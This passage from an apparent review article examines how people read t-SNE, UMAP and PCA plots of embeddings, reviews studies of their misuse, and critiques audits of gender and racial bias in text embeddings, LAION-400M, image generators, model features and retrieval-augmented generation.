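They also compared the perturbation score with three earlier diagnostics on a rolled-up sheet of 1,000 points, which t-SNE had torn in two. The new score marked the tear. EMBEDR and scDEED, which test whether the plot preserves a point's neighbourhood better than chance would, flagged most of the sheet. DynamicViz, which redraws the plot from resampled data, flagged the area around the tear but also both ends of the sheet. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents another package for showing distortion interactively.

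### Clustering before plotting

A user can avoid many of these problems by looking for clusters in the full space and using the plot only to display them. This is already common in single-cell analysis. *TopoMetry systematically learns and evaluates the latent geometry of single-cell data* describes the standard procedure, which applies PCA and then builds a neighbour graph. Both the plot and Leiden clustering, a method that looks for densely linked groups, use this graph.

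Coda and colleagues go further and build the plot from the clusters. Their program clusters the data, flattens each cluster separately, and then shifts, turns or mirrors the flat pieces without bending them. It looks for the arrangement that minimises

Σ (α δ_lm − d_lm)²

over pairs of items in different clusters, where δ_lm is the original distance and d_lm the distance on the page. With α = 1 the pieces may overlap. For ten equidistant clusters, the program arranged the pieces in a ring of radius 4.40. Their average diameter was 7.32, so the ring had room for only 2π × 4.40 / 7.32, or about four. A larger α spreads them out. t-SNE also widens gaps, but here the user knows the target factor and it is the same for all clusters.

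They tested this on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, measuring the original distances along the neighbour graph:

| Method | 30 nearest neighbours kept | Rank correlation of distances between digit classes |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE | 41% | 0.59 |
| UMAP | 40% | 0.57 |
| PCA | 9% | 0.45 |
| Clustering first, pieces flattened with TriMap | 38% | 0.72 |
| Clustering first, pieces flattened with Isomap | 37% | 0.73 |

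Clustering the data first gave a better overall arrangement and lost only a few more neighbours. The clusters matched the digits very closely, agreeing on 98.9% of all pairs of images, compared with about 82% for a random division into ten equal groups. But Coda and colleagues had adjusted the clustering to produce ten groups, and someone with an unlabelled collection wouldn't know the right number. If the clustering splits a real group in two, the plot can show a gap that isn't in the data. It is therefore worth repeating the clustering with other settings and on random subsets before drawing anything.

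## Studies of the people who read the plots

A person has to interpret a plot even when a program can count how many neighbours it preserves. De Bodt and colleagues note in their review that researchers have seldom studied how people do this. *Distances, Neighborhoods, or Dimensions?*, a blog post that teaches people to read such plots, quotes an early survey by Sedlmair and colleagues of 22 people who had used methods like PCA to analyse their data. Thirteen of them struggled and six failed.

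### Identifying and investigating

Some of the trouble comes from asking a plot the wrong kind of question. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, sort what readers do with a plot into seven tasks. Three are about identifying items or groups, and four are about investigating how large some difference is. They compared earlier benchmarks and user studies to decide which methods suit each task:

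| Task | What the reader wants to know | Methods they rate as suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood identification | Which items are most like this one? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Outlier identification | Does this item belong to a cluster? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Cluster identification | What groups are there? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Point distance | How different are these items? | PCA, multidimensional scaling |
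| Class separability | How distinct are the coloured classes? | PCA, multidimensional scaling |
| Cluster distance | How similar are these groups? | PCA, multidimensional scaling |
| Cluster density | How varied is each group? | PCA, multidimensional scaling |

The reason they give is that t-SNE and UMAP treat similarity as almost yes-or-no (two items are neighbours or they aren't), while PCA and multidimensional scaling treat distance as a quantity. Google's users wanted a tool for checking neighbours, finding clusters and finding meaningful directions. The first two are identification tasks, but none of the seven tasks covers the third.

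Most claims about bias belong with the investigation tasks. Someone who says that "nurse" lies closer to "woman" than to "man" is comparing two distances. Someone who looks at a plot of male-leaning and female-leaning words in two colours is judging class separability. Jeon and colleagues accept that t-SNE and UMAP show well how much coloured classes mix, but cite several studies in which these methods exaggerated the gap between classes. If the two colours form separate clumps in a t-SNE plot, gender probably affects which words are neighbours, but the width of the gap doesn't indicate how strong the effect is.

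### How accurately people read clusters

In *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave four reading tasks to 60 people, nearly all graduate students and most in computer science. The researchers plotted eight data sets with each of 12 methods. The data sets had 151 to 1,083 items, 7 to 194 dimensions and three to eight labelled classes. Each participant worked through all 96 plots for every task. The dots were grey, apart from a red point or cluster where the question needed one, and participants drew a loop around their answer.

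Precision is the share of the circled points that belong to the right class. Recall is the share of that class that was circled.

| Task | Average precision, 12 methods | Average recall, 12 methods | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the clusters | 69% | 67% | UMAP, 89% |
| Find the cluster of a marked point | 67% | 74% | UMAP, 86% |
| Find the cluster nearest to a marked one | 32% | 60% | UMAP, 44% |
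| Find the densest cluster | 29% | 46% | t-SNLE (a linear variant of t-SNE), 41% |

People were much better at identifying clusters than at comparing their distances or densities. Precision was low on both comparisons. For reference, someone who could see every class perfectly but guessed which was nearest would average about 28% on these data sets, and about 21% if they guessed which was densest.

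Xia and colleagues predicted that PCA would be the best method for finding the nearest cluster, but their results led them to reject the hypothesis. Precision was 44% with UMAP and 39% with PCA, a significant difference. Recall was 54% with UMAP and 74% with PCA. PCA tends to merge clusters, so a reader who circles a merged cluster includes most of the right class along with many points from other classes. The harmonic mean of average precision and average recall is 0.49 for UMAP, 0.51 for PCA and 0.55 for nonnegative matrix factorization, a less common linear method, so it isn't clear whether UMAP or PCA is better.

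Jeon and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people judge distances between clusters more accurately with methods like PCA. Only the recall figures, not the precision figures, support this. Computational tests give them better support, since PCA and multidimensional scaling preserved distances best overall in de Bodt and colleagues' comparison. But t-SNE kept the order of distances between classes better than PCA on Coda and colleagues' handwritten digits. The evidence on density is stronger, since multidimensional scaling and Isomap, which both try to preserve distances across the whole data set, significantly outperformed t-SNE and UMAP on precision and recall.

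The study's design also partly explains the high scores for finding clusters. Before the main study, 20 other people chose the settings for t-SNE, UMAP and six more methods. They knew the number and sizes of the classes, which an analyst with unlabelled data wouldn't know, and they picked the plots that showed the classes best.

Xia and colleagues also chose only data sets whose classes at least one method could separate. The 89% therefore measures how well people find clusters that exist. It doesn't measure how often they would see clusters in data that have none, which is a risk because people tend to see groups in random scatter. De Bodt and colleagues mention this "clustering illusion" when they call for ways to confirm a plot's clusters in the full space.

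### Two meanings of "outlier"

Jeon and colleagues rate t-SNE and UMAP as the best methods for identifying outliers. However, Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE limits how isolated a point can look, which suggests that it is poorly suited to this task.

The user evidence for the favourable rating is weaker than it looks. Jeon and colleagues write that Xia and colleagues showed t-SNE and UMAP to be the most effective methods for this task, but the experiment had no outlier task. In the closest task, participants circled the cluster that contained a point marked in red. In each data set, this point was the item with the lowest silhouette score, which puts it near the border of its class in the full space. Precision was 86% with UMAP and 85% with t-SNE, which makes sense because an item's neighbours largely determine where these methods place it. Every item in the test belonged to a class,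 and participants did not have to find the marked item themselves.

The two sides also use "outlier" differently. For Jeon and colleagues, identifying outliers includes deciding whether an item belongs to a cluster, which they say analysts typically do to check the quality of class labels. Bergam and colleagues mean an item that is far from everything else.

A t-SNE plot can be good for finding mislabelled items but bad for finding isolated ones. Suppose a news archive contains an article labelled "sport" whose nearest neighbours are all about economics. If the plot is coloured by label, the article will probably appear as a sport-coloured dot in the economics clump, where it is easy to see. If the archive also contains one article in a language that no other article uses, its vector may be far from all the others, but t-SNE may still draw it beside or even inside a clump.

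### How researchers use the plots in print

Jeon and colleagues reviewed papers in visual analytics, the field that builds interactive charts for data analysis, to see which questions people use their plots to answer in practice. They searched the main visualization journals and conferences from 2008 onward, the year t-SNE appeared, and kept 136 of the 312 papers they found. Of these, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. PCA and multidimensional scaling each appeared in more than 20 papers, and none of the other 14 methods appeared in more than four.

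Two coders recorded each paper's methods, its tasks and its stated reason for choosing a method. They counted a paper as a case of misuse if any of its methods didn't suit the task. Most papers used suitable methods for identification tasks, but far fewer did for investigation tasks. UMAP had the highest rate of misuse among the four main methods, but the rates for PCA and multidimensional scaling were also around 50%. The results were similar when the coders left out papers from before 2016 and 2019, when widely read guides to t-SNE and UMAP came out.

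In 44% of the papers, the coders found no stated reason for the choice of method. Others described t-SNE as a "default option" or cited the original UMAP paper for the claim that UMAP preserves global structure. One wrongly argued that t-SNE is stable because its optimisation is non-convex. Non-convexity is the reason different starting positions can produce different plots.

These judgements are fairly rough. Before the coders discussed their differences, their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.62. If they would have agreed half the time by chance, that means they agreed on 81% of cases. They settled the rest over three rounds of discussion. Where a paper didn't name its task, the coders inferred one from its case studies. For example, if an analyst drew a loop around a cluster, the coders recorded the task as cluster identification. Hardly any paper reported its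 settings, so they judged suitability by method alone, even though changing the perplexity can change what a t-SNE plot shows.

The larger limitation is that Jeon and colleagues didn't check any paper's conclusions against its data, so some of the papers they marked for misuse may have reached the right answer. Their count also depends on their table of suitable methods. They would have counted less misuse if they had treated cluster distance as an open question for UMAP, as Xia and colleagues' results would allow.

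### Why another review found more PCA

In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) concluded that scientists outside computer science use simple linear methods like PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP. They read 71 papers closely: 20 each from biology and chemistry, 17 from business and 14 from physics.

The two reviews differ partly because they used different search terms. Cashman and colleagues included "PCA", while Jeon and colleagues required a general phrase such as "dimensionality reduction" in the text and "visual analytics" or "visual analysis" in the title or abstract. A chemistry paper that used only the term "PCA" would therefore appear only in the first search. The data also differ by field. Among papers that reported the number of dimensions, the average was 12 in physics and 19 in business, compared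 with 751 in chemistry and 2,186 in biology. The biology and chemistry papers also used more nonlinear methods. With a dozen dimensions, two principal components may keep most of the variance. Text embeddings are closer to the biology data in their number of dimensions.

Cashman and colleagues also counted citations, which gave a different ranking from their close reading. They found 21,249 papers, in 20 subject areas outside computer science, mathematics and engineering, that cited at least one of the papers introducing 78 methods. t-SNE was among the three most cited methods in 18 of the 20 areas, PCA in 16, and UMAP in only two, biology and medicine. Citations probably understate the use of PCA, which dates from 1901 and is so familiar that many people use it without citing its origin.

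The close reading also shows what scientists do with a plot once they have it:

| Reading | Share of the 71 papers |
|---|---|
| Comparing several clusters | 65% |
| Giving meaning to axes, quadrants or regions | 48% |
| Relating the layout to another variable, for example by colour | 41% |
| Describing one cluster | 32% |
| Describing a single point | 13% |
| Comparing individual points | 11% |
| Describing outliers | 7% |

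The two most common ways of reading the plots often rely on large distances or meaningful axes. PCA provides both, within the limits of the variance it keeps, but the axes of a t-SNE or UMAP plot have no meaning. Cashman and colleagues found that people often misinterpreted the plots, especially when they read meaning into the layout. They warn that their sample of 71 papers can't fully represent the more than 50,000 that matched their search.

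### Why people choose the plots they do

To find out why misuse persists, Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use these methods in their work, six from visual analytics and six from other areas, including chemistry, bioinformatics and computer vision. Four knew of only t-SNE, UMAP and PCA, and two of these four could hardly tell them apart. Five said fellow researchers had recommended t-SNE and UMAP, and two followed the recommendations of advisors or senior colleagues without reservation. One said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification." Two had asked ChatGPT, which suggested the same three methods. Three used UMAP because they thought reviewers might object to anything less familiar.

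Eight of the 12 had adjusted the settings by hand to get a plot that was easy to interpret or attractive, with well-separated groups. Four admitted that they didn't understand what the settings did. Choosing settings this way can produce a plot with clusters even when the data has none. Suppose one setting in ten gives convincing clumps for data without clusters. Someone who tries 20 settings and keeps the plot with the clearest groups would then have an 88% chance of ending up with convincing clumps, if the results are independent.

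In an experiment reported in *Understanding Bias in Perceiving Dimensionality Reduction Projections*, Doh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found that practitioners choosing a plot for analysis were swayed by its "visual interestingness", at the expense of its faithfulness to the data. The effect was stronger when colours marked the classes and when people had less time to look. De Bodt and colleagues add that clear separation between classes is part of what draws people's attention. Colouring words by gender or documents by topic may therefore make people trust a plot more, even though it doesn't move the points.

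The preference isn't universal. In an older study by Lewis and colleagues, summarised by de Bodt and colleagues, novices preferred plots with gradual transitions, while experts preferred gradual or clustered plots depending on the data. Xia and colleagues' participants ranked 12 methods by how well they separated clusters, and put UMAP first and t-SNE second. These rankings correlated at about 0.75 with accuracy at finding clusters, so they were a fair guide for that task, but a poor one for judging distances. Nonnegative matrix factorization ranked last, yet had the highest recall and the second-highest precision for finding the nearest cluster.

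Jeon and colleagues also interviewed eight specialists in these methods. Five blamed the polished software for t-SNE and UMAP, because alternatives are harder to find and run. Two suspected that people have a built-in preference for well-separated clusters. All eight agreed that misuse persists, but Jeon and colleagues had recruited them from researchers whose papers address the problem, shown them examples of misuse and asked why it continues, so the panel was hardly neutral. Both sets of interviews help identify reasons for misuse but are too small to show how common each reason is.

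Jeon and colleagues recommend choosing settings by a quality score that fits the task instead of by eye, then checking where the plot is distorted. They also suggest software that warns users about doubtful settings, but worry that full automation would give people even less reason to learn what the methods do.

### Do the tools help people find bias?

None of these studies asked people to look for a social bias, and neither did the other user studies that de Bodt and colleagues summarise. They therefore don't show whether an interactive plot helps people find gendered or racial associations faster or more accurately, though someone may have tested this elsewhere.

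Evaluations of new tools tend to measure users' opinions of them. *Visualizing High-Dimensional Graph Embeddings via Informed Multi-View Projections* (2026) presents DataFly, a program for exploring embeddings of networks from several viewpoints. Four people, two of them visualization experts, tried it and gave it median ratings of 4.5 for both visual appeal and interaction. They noticed that the Westeros and Essos storylines in a network from *Game of Thrones* were clearly separate in nearly every view. One of the non-experts said they wouldn't have believed this without the visualization. The remark shows that a plot can persuade people, which is harmful if the pattern isn't real.

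The Embedding Comparator study came closer to a proper test because it compared two ways of working, but it didn't check people's insights, and its subject was language change. *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a separate survey of 133 papers on making such plots more reliable, found that researchers mostly propose new methods and pay less attention to evaluating or interpreting them.

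It wouldn't be hard to test directly whether these tools help people find bias. Researchers could edit a training text so that some job titles appear more often with "she" and others more often with "he", train word vectors on it, and keep a list of the associations they planted. One group of participants would explore the vectors with an interactive plot, a second with neighbour lists, and a third with a plain table of gender scores. The researchers would then count how many planted associations each group found, how long it took and how many false ones it reported. They would also need some vectors with no planted associations, because a tool may lead people to report more bias only by making them readier to see it.

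## Audits of models and data collections in use

Nobody deliberately added the associations in a commercial embedding model, so an auditor has no list of known associations to check findings against. Most audits instead compare several models on the same words, two versions of the same text, or search results with their underlying captions.

### Job titles in nine embedding models

Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Text Embedding Models*, compared nine models, including paid services from OpenAI, Amazon, Cohere, AI21 and Voyage AI. They gave each model almost 60 job titles and recorded how much more strongly it associated each title with "woman" than with "man", and with "girl" than with "boy". They give no formula, but the score appears to be the difference between two similarities, positive when a title leans female and negative when it leans male.

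| Model | Strong female lean | Strong male lean |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 v1 | nurse, nanny, housekeeper | captain, maestro, mechanic |
| Amazon Titan v1 | secretary, hairdresser, nurse | maestro, manager, captain |
| Cohere English v3 | homemaker, nurse, housekeeper | captain, manager, skipper |
| Voyage 01 | socialite, secretary, nanny | mechanic, chief, skipper |
| DistilBERT (trained for search) | housekeeper, nurse, socialite | philosopher, janitor, magician |
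| OpenAI ada-002 | homemaker, socialite, nurse | manager |
| BGE large | sheriff, hairdresser, nurse | boss, CEO, manager |
| BERT large | broadcaster, interior designer, bookkeeper | protégé, mechanic, tailor |
| Llama 2 70B | guidance counselor, construction worker, supervisor | none |

In most of the models, caring and household jobs lean female and positions of authority lean male, much as in the older word vectors. But "CEO" leans female in the OpenAI model and in Llama 2. "Sheriff" has one of the strongest female leans in the BGE model, possibly because Rakivnenko and colleagues tested the Chinese-language version on English words.

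In Llama 2, every job leans female, and "construction worker" is among the most female-leaning, which no familiar stereotype would explain. It seems more likely that "woman" and "girl" are closer than "man" and "boy" to almost everything in that space. Scoring unrelated words, such as "gravel" and "Tuesday", would test this, and subtracting their average score would remove the shift, but the study has no such control. BERT could have the same problem in the other direction, since most jobs lean male there.

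The sizes of the scores are also hard to compare between models. They run from about −0.02 to 0.02 in the Voyage model and from about −0.2 to 0.5 in DistilBERT, and Rakivnenko and colleagues conclude that the Voyage model is less biased. That conclusion may be wrong if the Voyage vectors lie in a narrower cone, which would make all differences between cosines smaller. Dividing each score by the spread of cosines between random words in the same model would make the comparison fairer.

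The direction of gender bias can depend on the word pair, even within one model. Cohere's model places "cleaner", "accountant" and "lawyer" closer to "man" than to "woman", but closer to "girl" than to "boy". All nine models date from 2024 or earlier. Companies have since built embedding models on large language models, and comparable audits of these seem to be rare.

### Job titles inside a sentence

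A model like BERT gives a word a different vector in each sentence, so the vector for "plumber" could move towards the female side in "She is a plumber". Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) tested whether this happens in *Is She Even Relevant?*, using a Dutch BERT they trained on 508 books, about 26 million words. Their result comes from a small research model and may not carry over to commercial ones.

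To find a gender direction, they collected sentences containing words from a list of 60 gendered pairs, such as mother and father, and trained a linear classifier to tell the male words from the female ones. The classifier was right on more than 92% of words it hadn't seen. The best single coordinate gave 77% accuracy on its own, but removing it made almost no difference, so the model spreads gender over many coordinates.

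They then built 5,148 sentences of the form "The woman is a plumber" and checked on which side of the gender direction the job title fell. It matched the subject in 82.5% of the sentences that fitted the stereotype and 43.7% of those that didn't. Rearranging their figures for job titles without a feminine ending shows how little the subject mattered:

| Job | Title on the male side after a male subject | Title on the male side after a female subject |
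|---|---|---|
| Mostly men | 93% | 91% |
| Mostly women | 40% | 40% |

For women in mostly male jobs, titles with a feminine ending, such as *directrice* (female director), landed on the female side 83% of the time, compared with 9% for neutral titles. Klein and colleagues conclude that the model relies on word endings and makes little use of the pronoun or noun that gives the person's gender.

The test records only the sign of each vector's score, so the subject may have moved many vectors without changing the sign. The classifier adds a constant before it checks the sign, but the score as defined leaves that constant out, so zero may not be the right boundary. Reporting the average shift in score between "the man is" and "the woman is" would avoid both problems.

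### Feedback on school essays

Embeddings can also be used to audit other models. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, asked six chat models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for feedback on 600 student essays. They then swapped the gendered words in each essay ("he" became "she", "cowboys" became "cowgirls") and asked again. They used an OpenAI embedding model to turn each piece of feedback into 3,072 numbers, and compared the two sets by cosine distance.

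Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback significantly in all six models, but the reverse change did not, an asymmetry Du and colleagues call surprising. The shift was small, between 0.007 and 0.011. In a control run with unchanged essays, the average distance between pieces of feedback was 0.15 to 0.21, depending on the model.

As described, the test compares the two pieces of feedback on the same essay, then shuffles all the feedback and compares again as a control. Shuffling should increase the distance, because most pairs would then concern different essays, but it changed the average by at most 0.0003. The figures make more sense if the program averaged over all pairs of essays, in which case they measure how far the two groups differ as a whole.

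In the t-SNE plots, feedback on the original male essays and feedback on their female versions formed separate clusters for every model. Someone who saw only these plots would probably expect a much larger effect than a shift of 0.01.

In a second experiment, the essays stayed the same, but the prompt described the author as John from an all-boys school or Emily from an all-girls school. Feedback from three models differed between the two descriptions, with effect sizes of 0.20 for GPT-5 mini, 0.62 for GPT-4o mini and 1.19 for Llama 3 8B (0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large). Some of this difference could come from the names themselves, because feedback that begins "Well done, John" has a different vector from feedback that begins "Well done, Emily", even if the advice is identical. Replacing names and pronouns with placeholders before computing the vectors would show whether it does.

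Du and colleagues also read samples of the feedback. They found that the feedback left students more room to make their own choices when the cues were male and was more controlling when the cues were female. This finding is more informative than the distances because it shows how the feedback changed.

### Searching LAION-400M by nearest neighbour

LAION-400M is a public collection of 413,871,335 images from the web, each paired with the description from its web page. Its curators released it in 2021 as an open alternative to the private data behind CLIP. They used CLIP to filter the collection, keeping only pairs whose image and text embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. They also published a search page that returned the images nearest to a visitor's query.

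For *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) tried the search page in September 2021. Searches for ordinary words with even a weak link to women returned pornography, including depictions of rape. The queries included "Aunty", "Mummy", "Abuela" (Spanish for grandmother), "Asian", "Nigerian", "Latina", "big" and "small". They also tried "CEO", "beautiful", "handsome", "terrorist" and "best president". They concluded that the search engine risked amplifying a hypersexualised and misogynist image of women, and that some results recalled Eurocentric and potentially white-supremacist ideologies.

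These results don't show how common such images are. If only one image in 10,000 were pornographic, there would still be about 41,000 of them, enough to fill the first page for hundreds of queries. Which images count as nearest also depends on CLIP, so the results could be partly due to flaws in the model.

Birhane and colleagues raised this second objection themselves and ran a check that doesn't use CLIP's distances. They searched the descriptions for three words and counted how many of the matches also had one of seven terms, such as "porn" or "sex", in the description or web address. The last column shows how many of those the collection's CLIP-based filter marked as unsafe.

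| Word | Descriptions | Also with a listed term | Of these, marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 164 (1%) |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 273 (10%) |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 918 (9%) |

The curators had estimated that less than 1% of the whole collection was unsafe. Both figures could be right, since the three words occur in only about 0.02% of the descriptions. The overall rate can be low even when the rate for particular groups is very high.

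The exact percentages are less certain, because the seven terms include "hot" and "adult", so an advertisement for an adult-sized nun costume would count. The paper doesn't specify whether the program matched only whole words for these terms. If it also matched parts of words, every web address containing "photo" would count, because "photo" contains "hot". The search for "desi" must have matched whole words, because otherwise "design" would have raised the count far above 34,516 descriptions. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that real filtering would need much more sophisticated methods. Counting the seven terms in random descriptions would have shown how often they appear anyway.

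*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), a newer audit, summarises some of the work that followed. One study found that hateful text was more common in LAION-2B than in the smaller LAION-400M. Another compared the original CLIP with OpenCLIP, an open model of the same size trained on LAION-400M, and found more gender bias in OpenCLIP and more racial bias in the original.

### From CLIP to image generators

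Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by an embedding of the user's prompt. In *Bias Begets Bias*, Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024) asked what happens if the vector for "nurse" is very close to the one for "woman nurse".

Let L be the fastest rate at which the noise-removal step can change as the prompt vector moves, and T the length of the process. They prove that if

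|e(nurse) − e(woman nurse)| ≤ ε / (L√T),

where e is a prompt's vector, then the two prompts give any kind of image with probabilities that differ by at most ε. The proof adds up the differences between the two processes over all the steps and converts the total into a difference in probability. With ε = 0.05, if "woman nurse" produces a woman 99% of the time, "nurse" must do so at least 94% of the time.

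Kuchlous and colleagues admit that this degree of closeness is an extremely strong requirement. The theorem doesn't apply to a prompt that is only somewhat closer to one gender, so it doesn't fully support their broader claim that a balanced generator needs an unbiased embedding.

Their experiment is closer to the ordinary case. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the gender balance of the generated images for different occupations followed the bias in CLIP's vectors, but the training images were also unbalanced, and either could have been the cause. They therefore trained a new model on balanced images of nurses, philosophers and people in general, using prompt vectors in which "nurse" was closer to "woman" and "philosopher" to "man". The model drew mostly female nurses, mostly male philosophers and a roughly even mix of people. They tested only three prompts, but using balanced training images rules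 out image imbalance as the explanation.

Biased embeddings can also distort the tests that developers use to compare image generators. CLIPScore rates an image by the cosine between its vector and the prompt's. On the same set of photographs, those of men scored 0.02 higher than those of women for "doctor" and 0.061 lower for "nurse". A generator that drew only male doctors and only female nurses would score more than 5% higher than a balanced one. Kuchlous and colleagues suggest scoring each image against both "male doctor" and "female doctor" and keeping the higher score, which nearly removed the advantage.

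### Bias clusters among 20,000 labels

Some image classifiers choose from thousands of labels, far too many to check one at a time. Bäuerle, Turker and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Identification of Problematic Bias in Large Label Spaces*, describe a plug-in for TensorBoard, Google's program for monitoring machine-learning models, that looks for groups of related labels with the same bias. It measures how often a label x and an attribute y, such as "male", occur together:

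ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −ln p(x, y).

Normalised pointwise mutual information is 0 if two labels occur together as often as expected by chance, 1 if they only occur together and −1 if they never do. Suppose 1% of photographs have the label "boxing", 20% show a man, and 0.8% have both. The score for boxing and men is 0.29. If 10% show a woman and 0.05% have both a woman and the label "boxing", the score for boxing and women is −0.09. The label is therefore more strongly associated with men, by a difference of 0.38.

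The user keeps only the labels with a large gap, and the program draws them as a UMAP plot coloured by score. In an example with about 20,000 labels from Open Images, a public photograph collection, boxing labels formed a cluster among those that leaned male.

The plot's positions and colours come from different sources. The positions come from GloVe vectors of the label names, so a clump means that the names are related, regardless of how the classifier treats them. GloVe's own gender associations may also pull some male-leaning names together. Any clump will look male, because the filter has already removed every label without a strong male lean. To find out whether boxing labels as a group lean male, one would have to count the boxing labels that the filter removed.

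Bäuerle and colleagues had five software engineers and a project manager try the plug-in. Unlike the reader studies of t-SNE and UMAP, this one asked people to look for social bias. All six found labels they considered problematic and groups of similar labels with a similar bias. One said of the plot, "this is something that we just couldn't get access to before". But nobody did the same tasks with the spreadsheets that such teams normally use, and the study had no list of known biases to check the answers against.

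### Maps of learned features

Chat models also have internal vectors, which are long lists of numbers representing many overlapping concepts at each point in a text. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that is trained to rewrite each list as a sum of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. Each feature has a fixed direction, and researchers work out what it stands for by reading the texts that activate it.

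In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Each feature has a direction, so its nearest neighbours can be listed, and the researchers published interactive UMAP maps of some neighbourhoods. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is close to features for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors and the 1906 earthquake. A feature for inner conflict is close to features for relationship breakups, divided loyalties and the phrase "catch-22".

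These clusters make sense, but their size depends partly on how large the dictionary is. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became eleven narrower ones in the largest. A crowded region therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned more about a subject or gives it more weight.

The researchers also found features for gender bias, racist claims and slurs. A feature that responds to discussions of sexism could help a model recognise sexism or produce it, so finding one on a map is not evidence of prejudice. To learn what a feature does, researchers can increase its activation and see how the output changes. When they raised a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its normal maximum, Claude alternated between writing racist rants and condemning itself for them. This shows that the feature can affect the output, but not that it does so in normal use.

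Marks, Rager and colleagues, in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), used features to correct a biased classifier. It was trained to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it relied heavily on gender. After they switched off the features that a person judged irrelevant to the job, it did much better on balanced biographies. They chose those features by measuring their effect on the classifier's output and reading examples, without a map.

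In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), Li, Michaud and colleagues studied the overall arrangement of features in a Google model. They searched for parallelograms like the one formed by man, woman, king and queen, and these became much clearer after they removed distracting directions such as word length. They also found that features for mathematics and code lie together in their own region.

Researchers can also plot a model's activity directly. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) did this for language models that grade other models' answers, and found that inputs that trigger a known grading bias formed clusters separate from ordinary inputs. Colouring the same plot by grade and by data set showed no match with the clusters, so neither explains the separation. Other users of such plots could easily copy this check. The check doesn't rule out that the two kinds of input differ in wording, which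 would separate them even in a fair judge.

### Does bias in the geometry predict biased behaviour?

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable correlation between bias in word vectors and bias in the applications that use them. They scored English vectors with three of the gender comparisons from the Word Embedding Association Test, two of which concern career or science words. They changed the bias in two ways, by dropping up to 5% of the training sentences to make stereotypes rarer or more common, and by pushing the vectors of word pairs like "she" and "housekeeper" apart or together. They measured bias in each application as the gap between groups in precision and recall.

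The results differed by task. When working out whom a pronoun refers to, the researchers found a moderate positive correlation with word2vec and none with fastText. They found no overall relationship for English hate speech, where the gap in recall rose with the association score when they moved the vectors but fell when they changed the training sentences. In Spanish, gender bias showed no positive correlation in any condition.

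Part of the reason may be that the association test used the wrong words. Career words are relevant to the pronoun task, which is about jobs, but have little to do with abusive tweets. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words taken from each application's own test data. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns, but there was still little or none for hate speech. Even with vectors that had an association score of 0, there was a gap of about 0.1 in the pronoun program's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.

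*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) examined an internal measure of gender bias that had correlated strongly with behaviour when researchers calculated both on the same data set. When the internal measure came from a different data set, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in behaviour. So a general bias score for a model is of little use for predicting what a particular application will do.

The link is much stronger where the application uses the distances directly, as in the image retrieval that Ghate and colleagues studied. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, extended this to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chat model answers a question using a document that an embedding model fetches. They wrote questions that either a man or a woman could answer, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?", and defined bias as the share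 of women in the answers minus the share of men. Without a document, the six chat models scored between −0.51 and −0.67, so at least three quarters of their answers were men.

They then retrained one small embedding model in many different ways, so that its top result ranged from mostly men to mostly women, and connected 20 of the resulting versions to each chat model. The bias of the whole system followed a straight line:

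system bias = s × embedding bias + chat model's own bias + noise.

The slope s measures how strongly the chat model follows the document. If s is 0.8 and the chat model's own bias is −0.52, the system is balanced when the embedding bias is 0.65, with women in more than 80% of the top documents. A balanced search would leave the system biased toward men, so Kim and colleagues recommend biasing the search toward women.

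The strong link is not very surprising for these questions, because a chat model that receives a page about the gymnast Simone Biles will probably name her. The documents had less influence on political questions, where the model had to choose between a liberal and a conservative statement. Kim and colleagues measured the embedding bias by the gender of the top result. Their work therefore shows that skewed neighbour lists lead to skewed answers, but they did not test whether a gender direction or a plot would have predicted the skew.

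Real systems usually fetch several documents. In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025), fetching ten stereotyped documents increased gender bias in every chat model tested, and fetching anti-stereotyped ones reduced it. The experiment changed the documents but kept the same embedding model. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that few researchers have studied how bias spreads through several documents at once.

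Without such a direct path from association to output, the evidence that one affects the other is weak. Across the eight chat models that judged Chilean surnames, Abdullah X found a correlation of 0.20 between the strength of a model's status associations and its favouritism in decisions. With only eight models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. A finer comparison of 80 combinations of model and surname pair, which are not independent of each other, gave a correlation of 0.07. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest status associations but showed almost no favouritism in its decisions.

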